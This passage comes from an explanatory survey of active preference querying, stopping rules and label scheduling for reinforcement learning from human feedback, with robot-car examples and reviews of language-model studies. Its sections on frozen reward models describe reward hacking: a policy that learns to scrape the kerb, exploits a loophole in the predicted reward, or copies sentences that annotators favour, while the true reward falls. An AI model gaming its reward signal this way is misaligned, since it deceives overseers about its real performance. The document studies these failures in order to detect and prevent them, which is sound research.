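Halving the regret takes four times as many queries, and Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. The table leaves out very large factors, so it can't be used to set a real query budget. One term in the full regret bound is $d^{17/2}H^{11/2}$, which is about $9 \times 10^{15}$ for six features and 50 steps. Wu and Sun acknowledge that such factors may be much larger than necessary.

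Like LRPO-OD's determinant, the test does not account for how predictable an answer is. If one model puts the first trajectory ahead by 5 and another by 10, the program still queries the human, even though both models give that trajectory a more than 99% chance of being preferred under Bradley–Terry. An engineer can avoid these queries by converting each model's prediction to a probability before comparing them, but the proof would no longer apply directly.

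### What an answer is worth

A different test estimates how much an answer would improve what the agent does next. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses it for deployed robots. The robot first trains on many versions of its task, such as driving for passengers who want different speeds and lanes. Once deployed, it doesn't know which version applies, but it can ask its user to choose between two actions.

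Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in the current state $s$, which depends on the version of the task. The expected value of information is

$$\text{EVOI} = \sum_{i=1}^{2} P(\text{answer } i)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\mid \text{answer } i\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

The program sends the query with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold. The paper's formula takes the maximum inside the average over tasks, which would give every query a value of zero, but the paper's text describes the version above.

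Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry, and its passenger is equally likely to be in a hurry or cautious. Overtaking is worth 10 to a hurried passenger and 0 to a cautious one, while slowing down is worth 4 and 6 respectively. If the car doesn't ask, either action is worth 5 on average. If it asks and the answer is always accurate, it gets 10 or 6, an average of 8, so the query is worth 3. If the answer is accurate 90% of the time, the query is worth 2.4. On an empty road where both kinds of passenger want the same thing, the query is worth nothing, however uncertain the car is about which kind it is carrying.

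Twenty-two people tried the value-based method in a driving simulator, along with one method that asked when uncertain and one that asked at random times. Each person took five drives with each method. The value-based method averaged 8.2 queries, compared with 10.3 for the uncertainty method and 8.8 for random timing. Among people who cared more about speed than lane, its average speed was 8% away from what they wanted, compared with 15% for the uncertainty method and 11% for random timing.

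The uncertainty method sent an average of 8.5 queries that were the same as the one just before, while the value-based method sent none. This is probably because the uncertainty method sent queries in response to uncertainty about the current state even when the answer could not remove it. Participants also rated the value-based method clearly higher for asking at important moments, but its lead over the uncertainty method on the other four ratings was not statistically significant.

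The method assumes that the user answers instantly, which is unrealistic in city traffic. The calculation also leaves out questions the robot could ask later in the same run. Someone has to train the robot on a range of tasks that includes what the user wants before it can ask anything useful.

*Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (2024) uses a simpler trigger. Each query has a cost, and the agent considers asking only when the two highest expected rewards are close. This is easy to calculate, but closeness alone does not show that an answer would help. If two options are equally good, their expected rewards will stay close after any number of answers, and the choice between them won't matter.

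### Asking when progress stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) decides when to query based on the agent's recent progress instead of the information in a particular question. Its rule, SPARQ, requests help if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It also sets a total budget and a waiting period after each request, so that one bad stretch doesn't use up all the help.

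In SPARQ, the robot requests an action from the teacher rather than a comparison, and carries out that action in place of its own. The method is therefore only indirect evidence about when to request preference labels.

Its one test was a simulated robot arm that had to reach and grasp a cube on a table.

| When the arm requested help | Share of budget used | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 61% |
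| At random | 12.6% | 100% |
| SPARQ | 13.2% | 100% |
| Always | 26.6% | 100% |

SPARQ used about half as much help as always asking, but random timing used slightly less and succeeded just as often. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task is so simple that help is useful at almost any moment. They report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random timing, and they expect a bigger advantage on harder tasks. They had not yet tested this or checked the results over multiple random seeds. So far, the experiment shows that the arm did not need help at every opportunity, but not that stalled progress is a good time to ask.

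The rule would also be harder to apply to preference learning. SPARQ can measure progress by the arm's distance from the cube, but the robot car's engineer has only the predicted reward. If the predicted reward kept rising because the agent had found a loophole, the rule would trigger no queries when labels were most needed.

### When a wrong model stops asking

Threshold rules can also make the program skip queries that would reveal its mistakes. Suppose the car's reward model includes speed and smoothness but not distance from pedestrians. The first 100 labels about speed come from an empty car park, where people prefer the faster car. Later, the car passes a pedestrian quickly in one clip and slowly in another. The speed difference scores only 0.1, so the program skips the query and assumes that faster is better, when the person would have chosen the slower clip.

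The matrix test cannot detect this problem, because its score depends on the features and the number of labels, not on whether the answers matched the predictions. Other tests can miss similar problems. The guarantee from Sekhari and colleagues requires the person's true preference function to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the remaining candidates may all predict the wrong option. Networks in an ensemble can share a mistake because they were trained on the same labels. And if a passenger wants something outside the tasks that Myers and colleagues trained the robot on, the robot cannot infer it from any answer.

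Held-out labels may not reveal the error either, since they come only from pairs that passed the test. The engineer also needs labels for some pairs that failed it.

A simple remedy is to audit the rule by asking the person about a few randomly chosen skipped pairs. Suppose each of the car's 20 rounds has 30 candidate pairs, and the program asks about 15 of them and audits one in ten of the rest. That makes about 30 audits, which take 5% of the 600 labels and about three minutes of the person's time.

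The engineer then compares the answers with the predictions. If the reward model gave each expected answer a probability of 95% and those probabilities are correct, about 1.5 of the 30 audits should contradict the prediction, and the chance of five or more doing so is less than 2%. If the expected answer actually has only a 5% chance for a fifth of the skipped pairs, the chance of at least five contradictions is 85%. If this is true for only a tenth of the pairs, the chance falls to 41%. Thirty audits will usually catch a widespread error but may well miss a less common one, even if it involves pedestrians. The engineer should audit more often in situations where mistakes would be dangerous, instead of relying on an even random sample.

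With audits, the number of labels also no longer has a fixed limit and keeps growing as long as the agent runs. If the program audits one in ten skipped pairs, 10,000 skipped pairs take 1,000 labels. Auditing the $t$-th skipped pair with probability $1/\sqrt t$ would reduce this to about 200. But the program would then be slow to notice if people changed their minds late in training, so a constant rate is safer when preferences may shift.

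If the audits reveal too many surprises, the engineer should watch the surprising clips before changing the threshold. In the car example, a lower threshold would only produce more questions about speed and smoothness, but the reward model needs a new feature for distance from pedestrians. If people have changed their minds, the engineer should drop the outdated labels from both the reward model and $\Sigma$ so that the program asks about those differences again.

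## Deciding when to stop asking

An engineer with a budget of 600 labels does not have to use them all. If the robot car's reward model is good enough after 400, the other 200 take 20 minutes of a person's time and change little. But stopping at 400 is a mistake if the car still needs to learn something it can learn only from later labels. The table compares four rules for deciding when to stop.

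| Rule | Asking ends when | What the engineer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget spent | The last label arrives | A total | Ignores what the labels have taught |
| Performance flat | Several rounds bring no clear improvement | A measure of performance | Can end on a temporary plateau |
| Next query not worth its cost | The best remaining query costs more than its answer is worth | A model of how people answer and a cost per query | Fails if either is wrong |
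| Target accuracy reached | The policy is close enough to the best one, with a stated confidence | A tolerance and an acceptable chance of failure | Known guarantees need far too many labels |

Most preference-learning experiments use a fixed query budget, which makes it easy to compare methods and schedule annotators. However, the engineer has to set the number of queries before knowing how quickly the agent will learn.

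Waiting until performance is flat avoids this problem, but a plateau is hard to detect with human teachers. The engineer can ask a person to compare clips from the newest policy with clips from three rounds ago. With 30 comparisons, the standard error of the preference rate is about 9 percentage points. If people would prefer the newer policy 60% of the time, the engineer needs about 100 comparisons to distinguish that from no improvement.

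A plateau can also mean that the agent needs more help. The SPARQ rule requests help when progress stalls, instead of stopping. Before ending the queries, the engineer should use one more round of them on behaviour that few labels cover and check whether performance improves.

### Measuring an answer in bits

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. Its unit is the bit, the amount someone learns from the result of a fair coin toss. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use it both to choose queries and to decide when to stop. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The information gain of a query is

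$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\text{answer}\mid\theta)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the two answers. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the weights, because people hesitate over close pairs and make mistakes. The program estimates both terms by drawing many sets of weights that fit the labels so far and predicting the answer with each.

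Suppose half of the sampled sets of weights predict that the person will certainly choose the left clip, and the other half predict the same for the right clip. The first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the query is expected to provide 1 bit of information. If the two clips are identical, every set of weights gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. Both terms are 1 bit, so the query is expected to provide no information.

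Volume removal, an older score for choosing queries, depends only on how unpredictable the person's answer is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score. A stopping rule based on this score might never stop the queries, because the program could always show the same clip twice.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal every time. Fifteen people then answered queries on two simulated tasks, and twelve answered queries on a real robot arm, with 15 queries from each method. Participants found the information-gain queries easier, and on the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those queries.

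### The stopping theorem

Suppose each query $Q$ has a cost $c(Q)$, also measured in bits. The theorem states that the program should stop if and only if

$$\max_Q\,\big[I(Q)-c(Q)\big] < 0,$$

that is, if even the best remaining query costs more than it is worth.

For example, suppose the person never makes mistakes and the program asks a query only if it expects the answer to provide at least 0.3 bits of information. Early on, it finds a query whose two answers are equally likely. The expected information is 1 bit, 0.7 more than the threshold, so the program asks. Later, the best remaining query has a 95% chance of one answer and a 5% chance of the other. The expected information is $0.05\times4.32+0.95\times0.074 \approx 0.29$ bits, slightly below the threshold, so the program stops asking. With this threshold, the program keeps asking as long as some query's less likely answer has a chance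 of about 5.3% or more. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, that minimum chance would fall to about 1.3%.

It might seem that the program should look further ahead, in case several weak queries are worth asking together. Bıyık and colleagues show that they are not. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so on average a query adds no more information after other answers than it would on its own. For any list of $k$ queries,

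$$I(Q_1,\dots,Q_k)-\sum_{i=1}^k c(Q_i)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^k\big[I(Q_i)-c(Q_i)\big]\;<\;0.$$

Ten queries worth 0.29 bits each provide at most 2.9 bits and cost 3.

This proof covers lists of queries fixed in advance. If the program can choose follow-up queries based on earlier answers, the rule sometimes stops too early. Suppose the program assigns a 95% probability to a passenger not minding a rough ride. If the passenger does mind, bumps and sharp turns are equally likely to be the reason. Asking about rough rides is worth 0.29 bits and asking first about bumps is worth 0.17, both below the 0.3 bits needed to justify a query, so the rule stops. But there is a 5% chance that the passenger does mind, and a follow-up about the reason would then be worth a full bit. The first query loses about 0.014 bits on average and the possible follow-up adds $0.05\times0.7=0.035$, so asking would have been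 slightly better. With ten such follow-ups instead of one, stopping would forgo about 0.34 bits.

### How the rule did in simulation

Bıyık and colleagues tested the stopping rule in four simulated environments: an abstract system with six state variables, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches for a goal among obstacles. They made queries cheaper when the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, since people may find such pairs easier to interpret. If $x_i$ is the difference in feature $i$ and feature 1 differs most, the cost is

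$$c(Q) = \epsilon - |x_1| + \max_{j\neq 1}|x_j|.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ determines how soon the queries stop, and the team calibrated it on 100 simulated users. For each user, they measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, with 1 being a perfect match. They found the first query at which this score had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row, then calculated the $\epsilon$ that would have stopped the queries there. They set the constant to the average of these values over all users.

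The stopping rule was tested on 100 new simulated users. In all four environments, querying stopped near the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Results were similar when every query had the same cost.

These results show that the rule finds a good stopping point by its own measure, but not how well a robot trained at that point would behave. The calibration also had little to do with people's time. It set the cost from the point where learning levelled off for simulated users, whose true weights were known. In effect, the method applies a flat-performance rule to simulated users and uses the result for real ones. Nobody tested that last step, because the people in the study all answered a fixed number of queries.

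### What the rule depends on

The value of a query depends on the assumed rate of mistaken answers. If the rate is 10%, a query with evenly split predictions is worth 0.53 bits instead of 1. A program that asks only when a query is worth more than 0.3 bits then stops while there is still a 16% chance that the person has the less likely preference. If the assumed rate is 20%, even the best possible query is worth only 0.28 bits, so the program never asks anything. Assuming too low a rate is also harmful, because the program then gives each answer too much weight and is overconfident when it stops. A reward model that lacks a feature, such as distance from pedestrians, can make the program equally overconfident.

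A cost in bits is also hard to relate to a budget. If a label takes six seconds, a cost of 0.3 bits implies that every bit is worth 20 seconds of a person's time, but a bit about how the car brakes near pedestrians is surely worth more than a bit about how neatly it parks.

The query about the flower-bed penalty provides a full bit, so under the rule the engineer would keep asking, even though the answer doesn't affect how the car drives. With the measure that Ellis and colleagues use, queries lose their value once all the plausible rewards lead to the same behaviour. The engineer can stop then, even if the exact weights remain uncertain.

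The engineer could also measure each answer by how much it improves the agent's next choice, as Myers and colleagues do, and express the burden of asking in the same units as the reward. But then a rule that considers only the next question can stop too early. Suppose the car's usual route is worth 5 to every passenger. A scenic route is worth 8 to those who both like views and have time to spare, and 0 to everyone else. If each trait independently has a 50% chance, the scenic route is worth 2 on average. Learning that a passenger has one of the traits raises this to 4, which is still less than 5, so neither question alone would change the car's route or be worth anything. Asking both is worth 0.75 on average, because a quarter of passengers have both traits and gain 3 from switching to the scenic route.

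The theorem also requires a search over every possible query. Bıyık and colleagues could search 500,000 ready-made pairs in their simulations, but a car in training produces only clips of its current policy. If all the recent clips show it circling in a corner, there may be no query that yields 0.3 bits. The next policy may behave quite differently, so the engineer should skip the round and check again later rather than end the labelling.

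### Stopping at a stated confidence

Best-policy identification sets a target instead of a price. The engineer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a chance of failure $\delta$, and the final policy $\hat\pi$ has to satisfy

$$P\big(V^\star - V(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If the best driving policy is worth 10, then $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$ mean that at least 95% of training runs must end with a policy worth 9.5 or more. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for this problem as a rule for choosing which policy to run next, a rule for stopping, and a final choice of policy.

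Stopping rules exist for settings where the agent can observe its rewards. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a rule whose probability of stopping with the wrong policy is at most $\delta$. For policies that take risk into account, *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) uses the data to calculate how far the current policy could still fall short of the best one, and stops when that figure is small enough. Because these rules use the data as they arrive, training can end sooner on an easy task than on a hard one.

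Preferences provide much less information than numerical rewards. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) proves that, if preferences are sufficiently consistent, an algorithm can reach a target tolerance $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $H|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithms. With $H=50$ steps, $|S|=100$ states, $|A|=4$ actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 200 million comparisons, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. This number doesn't depend on the answers, so it doesn't fall if they turn out to be especially informative.

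Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, which appeared at a 2026 conference, combine old comparisons with new ones. Their algorithm, PSPL, starts from $N$ comparisons that someone has already made. These give it a range of plausible environments and rewards. In each of $K$ episodes it does the following:

1. It draws two plausible combinations of environment and reward at random.
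2. It calculates the best policy for each and runs both policies once.
3. It asks which trajectory is better and updates its estimates.

After the last episode, it returns the best policy for the most probable environment and reward. With probability at least $1-3\delta_1$, the policy's suboptimality is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,|S|^2|A|H^3\ln(2K|S||A|/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\ln(|S||A|H/\delta_1)\big)-\ln(|S||A|H/\delta_1)}}.$$

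The term $\delta_2$ represents the old comparisons. It is smaller when there are more of them, and when the person who made them knows the true reward better and applies it more consistently.

This does not give the engineer a usable stopping time. $K$ is fixed before training starts, and the algorithm never checks whether it could stop sooner. Choosing $K$ from the formula is also impractical. Suppose the engineer has the same 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and wants to be within 5% of the maximum total with 95% confidence. If the old comparisons are worthless, $\delta_2$ is close to 1 and the formula requires about 18 billion new comparisons.

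With 600 old comparisons and an error rate of 10%, $\delta_2$ falls below $10^{-47}$, and by the formula one new comparison is enough. One cannot be enough if all 600 show the car in the same corner. Agnihotri and colleagues note that coverage matters, but the formula has no term for which states the old comparisons cover.

The experiments use an approximation that lacks this guarantee. Before each refit, the program randomly drops about a quarter of the new comparisons and two fifths of the old ones, so that the resulting models differ where the data are inconclusive. This approximation did better than two earlier methods on two small simulated tasks.

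An engineer could use a similar method as an informal stopping test, refitting the car's reward model 100 times on different random subsets of the labels. For each refit, the program calculates how far the current policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. If the shortfall is within the tolerance in at least 95 cases, it is reasonable to stop. The test requires training up to 100 policies, so it suits a simple reward and a fast simulator. It is also untested, and it can't detect a mistake that all 100 models share.

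### Training against a frozen reward model

Labelling often ends before training does. The policy then continues to learn from a reward model that no longer changes, and true performance can fall while the predicted reward rises.

Suppose the reward model scores the car's usual approach to the goal at 8, a more direct approach at 8.8, and scraping along the kerb at 11. Their true values are 8, 9 and 3. Further training helps at first, because the car learns the direct approach. If training continues until the car learns to scrape along the kerb, its predicted reward rises from 8.8 to 11 while its true reward drops from 9 to 3. Ibarz and colleagues found this kind of failure in Atari games, and Bewley and Lecue found it in a maze and a landing task.

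Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the danger of over-optimisation depends on the number of labels in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They note that Gao and colleagues (2023) found that true reward first rises and then stalls or falls as optimisation continues, but found no clear rule for how the amount of data affects this.

One study used language-model text instead of robot behaviour, with a large reward model as the simulated teacher. It trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then froze them. For each of 128 new prompts, it generated 8,192 responses and picked the one that the frozen model scored highest among $N$ of them. A larger $N$ means stronger optimisation, because the search finds higher scores. For each number of labels, the study recorded the highest average true reward at any $N$.

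This peak rose very slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation. A $\ln M$ curve fit almost as well, at 99.0%, while $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3% and a straight line 57.1%. The pattern was similar when simulated noise reversed about a third of the labels.

A simple model explains the shape. Suppose the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the agent can do no better than pick the best of $2M$ draws. If every comparison is relevant to the task, the gain over a random choice is at most

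$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2M)\}}.$$

In this formula, $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. Picking the best of 10 responses corresponds to a $K$ of about 1.4, and picking the best of 8,192 to about 8.

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 600 | $3.77\sigma$ |
| 1,200 | $3.95\sigma$ |
| 300,000 | $5.16\sigma$ |

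With 500 times as many labels, the limit rises by only 37%. The useful amount of optimisation also grows slowly, since doubling the labels raises the limit on $K$ by about 0.7. More labels therefore let the engineer train somewhat longer after labelling ends, but they don't make it safe to train indefinitely.

The exact numbers may not carry over to the robot car. The formula assumes that a label gives no information about responses outside the comparison, whereas the car's reward model is supposed to generalise. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted ready-made responses instead of training a policy. To find the peak, they needed the true reward, which an engineer with human teachers does not have.

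*RePO* (2025) offers weaker evidence from language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Filtering out some of the preference data improved performance, but filtering out too much made it worse. This fits the idea that training on too little data leads to over-optimisation. However, filtering also changes which pairs remain, so the number of labels may not be the only cause.

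### Checking and repairing the final policy

The engineer should save part of the query budget for after the main round of labelling. With a budget of 600 queries, that might mean fitting the reward model to 480 labels, holding out 60 to check it, and saving the last 60 queries until the policy has finished training.

The held-back labels show whether the reward model is good enough to train on. If it predicts 80% of the 60 labels correctly, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. An engineer who uses the same 60 labels after every round to choose between reward models will tend to pick one whose score is partly due to luck, so it is better to leave 30 of them untouched until the end.

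People need to make new comparisons to catch loopholes that the policy discovers after the main labelling ends. The program should save a copy of the policy at that point. After further training, a person compares 30 pairs of clips without knowing which clip in each pair came from the saved policy and which from the final one. If the two policies are equally good, the final one will lose 20 or more comparisons only about 5% of the time, so a result that bad is a good reason to go back to the saved copy. If people would prefer the saved policy 70% of the time, the test still misses the decline in about 27% of cases.

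The engineer should also compare the result with the reward model's prediction. If the model predicts that the final policy will win 27 of the 30 comparisons and it wins 14, the predicted improvement isn't real, though the policy may not have become worse. Training longer on the same reward model would then be risky.

If the final policy fails, the 30 answers also label the behaviour that caused the problem. The engineer can add them to the reward model's training data, return to the saved policy and resume training, either stopping sooner or penalising the policy for moving too far from the saved copy. The engineer can then use the remaining 30 labels to test the repaired policy. If it fails in the same way, the reward model probably lacks a feature it needs, and the engineer should fix that before asking for more labels.

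## Scheduling labels when training language models

An engineer training a language model faces the same decisions as the robot car's engineer. The prompt, such as a user's question, serves as the state, and one complete response is a trajectory. Training usually starts from a model that already writes fluently, so even the first comparisons are worth judging, whereas comparisons of random driving often aren't.

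A language model can write dozens of responses in the time a person takes to compare two, so human reading time is the main constraint. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. At that speed, 600 labels take 40 hours. The project usually requested three comparisons per reading, one for each pair among three summaries, which reduces the average time per comparison to about 2.3 minutes. But three summaries have only six possible orders, so the three answers give at most 2.58 bits of information, rather than the 3 bits possible from independent comparisons.

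Reading this much text takes many annotators. They often come through an outside company, work at different hours and interpret the instructions differently, and someone has to check their answers. A round that takes three minutes with the car can take a week with text.

### Labels gathered in advance or during training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a cheerful style, continue them in a vividly descriptive style, summarise news articles and summarise Reddit posts. Workers hired through the company Scale AI picked the best of four responses. In one version of the method, the workers judged only text from the original model, before training began, while in the other they kept judging text from the newest version of the model during training.

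The second version used a falling schedule. Before the policy wrote its $n$-th response out of $N = 2$ million, the program had to hold

$$l(n) = l_0 + (l_{\text{total}} - l_0)\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{N}\Big)^2\right)$$

labels, where $l_0$ is the number collected at the start, and training paused if the annotators fell behind. The rate falls in a straight line to zero, so three quarters of the later labels arrive in the first half of the run and only 1% in the last tenth. The program refitted the reward model 19 times along the way.

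It also kept at least 1,000 unanswered queries in the queue to keep the annotators busy. With a queue of fixed length, queries wait longer as the labeling rate falls, so their labels are staler. If 50,000 labels arrive after the start, the first 1,000 take about 1% of the run to arrive, but three quarters of the way through, 1,000 labels take more than 4%.

For the two style tasks, the timing made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, annotators preferred the policy trained on labels collected throughout training to the one trained on labels collected beforehand 50% of the time for cheerful text and 52% for descriptive text. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, they preferred it 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news, according to the results table in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts and doesn't explain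 the difference. Chance may also account for part of the 64%, because annotators preferred the Reddit model with 60,000 labels to the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, and doubling the labels would not be expected to make a model worse.

Continuous labelling also caused practical problems. A bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and the team found it hard to work on one part at a time. By the time anyone noticed a careless annotator, some of that person's answers had already shaped the reward model. The summarising policies learned to copy whole sentences, and annotators preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts. The team suspects that annotators mainly checked for copying, which is quick, and it noticed the problem too late.

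Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches. The team labels text from the current policy, fits the reward model, trains the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then repeats. They cite a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues, which found in simulation that batches worked about as well as continuous labelling. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how a team can use the pause between batches. The researchers measured how often annotators agreed, showed them cases where they had disagreed, and occasionally labelled comparisons themselves as a check.

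### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta later ran such rounds on a much larger scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's early assistant, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's chat model of the same name.

| Project | New labels arrived | Number of comparisons | What the team retrained |
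|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 summaries | Continuously | Up to 60,000, each among four responses | The reward model, 20 times in one run |
| Anthropic's assistant | About weekly, for five weeks | 22,000, after 96,000 earlier ones on helpfulness | Reward models on old and new labels together, then new policies |
| Llama 2's chat model | Weekly | 1.4 million | Reward models as labels arrived, and five successive policies |

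Anthropic collected helpfulness comparisons in three stages. For the first 44,000, people judged responses from the starting model. For the next 52,000, the program usually wrote 16 responses and showed people the one that an early reward model scored highest. For the last 22,000, collected at about 4,400 a week, people judged responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

The weekly rounds were meant to collect more labels for very good responses. A reward model is least reliable on these because a mediocre model rarely writes any for people to label. A policy trained to score highly writes more of them. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied, so the team showed people responses from several versions of the policy at once. This also let the team compare the versions without collecting extra labels.

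Annotators clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the last stage. But the preferred assistant had also trained on about 20% more labels and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a fairer test. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 labels each, one using only first-stage labels and the other using about 15,000 from each stage. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on labels from every stage.

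Compared with the GPT-2 result, this is stronger evidence that labels on an improved policy are more useful than labels on the original one. It doesn't show that rounds should be weekly, because the experiment didn't compare weekly rounds with monthly ones, and a third of the better dataset came from the second stage, which needed no weekly retraining. As Bai and colleagues acknowledge, the annotators probably also improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for that reason too.

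Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. *Llama 2* reports that, as in the robot experiments, the team collected labels on the newest version before each new round of training to keep the reward model accurate. The reward models were still improving with more labels when the project ended. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. The team changed its training algorithm along the way and didn't train a version without fresh labels, so the paper can't show how much of the progress came from repeating the rounds.

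Meta found a risk in relying too much on recent behaviour. It trained the third version on only the best responses from the second, and the new model got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds in which the reward model learned from every label so far, while the policy trained directly on only the latest batches. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved, so that people spent their time on what it still did badly.

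Rounds can be longer when each ends with a public trial. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's chat characters between January 2024 and September 2025, or roughly one every six weeks. In week-long trials, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased use of the characters. This was Meta's goal, though more use doesn't necessarily mean better conversations.

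### Half the labels, with help from the model's own guesses

Ji and colleagues adapted their threshold rule to language models. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities imply a reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

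where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ is a constant. If the implied rewards of two responses differ by less than a threshold, the program uses the real label. If they differ by more, it trains on its own guess. (The printed formula has this the wrong way round, but the text and the results agree with the version given here.) With a threshold of 1.5, the program asks whenever it gives the likelier answer a probability below about 82%.

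The experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters and about 62,000 pairs of responses. The dataset already contained the labels, so nobody answered queries during training, and the program only counted the labels it looked up. The table gives the average score over six standard tests and the individual scores on two of them, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics.

| Training | Labels used | Truthfulness | Mathematics | Average |
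|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.4 | 27.9 | 57.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 41.9 | 29.7 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 41.4 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 59.0 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.4 | 20.4 | 58.1 |
| Real labels only, guesses left out | 43,000 | 41.8 | 28.8 | 58.5 |

With 52% of the labels, the active version did slightly better than ordinary training did with all of them. But ordinary training had nearly reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so stopping it early would have saved most of the same labels. The active version's slight lead comes entirely from the truthfulness test. On the other five tests, it averaged about 0.3 points less than ordinary training with all the labels.

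The last row suggests that choosing the uncertain pairs contributed little. When Ji and colleagues left out the guesses, the program used more labels than ordinary training that was stopped early, and it scored slightly lower. The gain came from the guesses, but they can also do harm. With 16,000 labels, the mathematics score fell well below where it had started.

### When random choice is hard to beat

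A more direct test was less favourable to active selection. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active and random selection while the policy kept generating new responses. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless or helpful, or to follow instructions. The active method first chose the prompts for which the model's output was most uncertain. From those, it took the response pairs whose implied rewards differed most, whereas Ji and colleagues' program selects the pairs whose implied rewards differ least.

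Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. Both produced policies that beat the starting model in roughly 50% to 60% of comparisons judged by a strong reward model. Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for training on random pairs to work well.

Active selection did help one fragile model. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general ability tests fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The effect was much smaller for stronger models, and active selection didn't raise the judges' estimates of how much people would prefer the responses.

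Each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long as a cycle of random selection. That slowdown is serious when a program supplies the labels within seconds, as in this study. If annotators need two days for a batch, a few extra minutes or hours of computing matter much less. The study tested only one active method and used no human labels.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had much more success with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, probably because their program had more to choose from. For each prompt, 30 different language models wrote a response, so the quality varied widely. An ensemble of reward models then estimated each response's reward and how uncertain the estimate was. One of the paper's two new selection rules picks the pair with the largest gap in reward that the uncertainty allows. For example, suppose the estimated rewards are 3 ± 1 for response A, 2 ± 0.5 for B and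 0 ± 2 for C. A could beat B by at most 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, but it could beat C by up to 4 − (−2) = 6, so the rule picks A and C.

With these rules, models trained on as little as a sixth of the labels matched or beat those trained on datasets built by fixed rules. A large language model supplied all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many human labels the rules would save.

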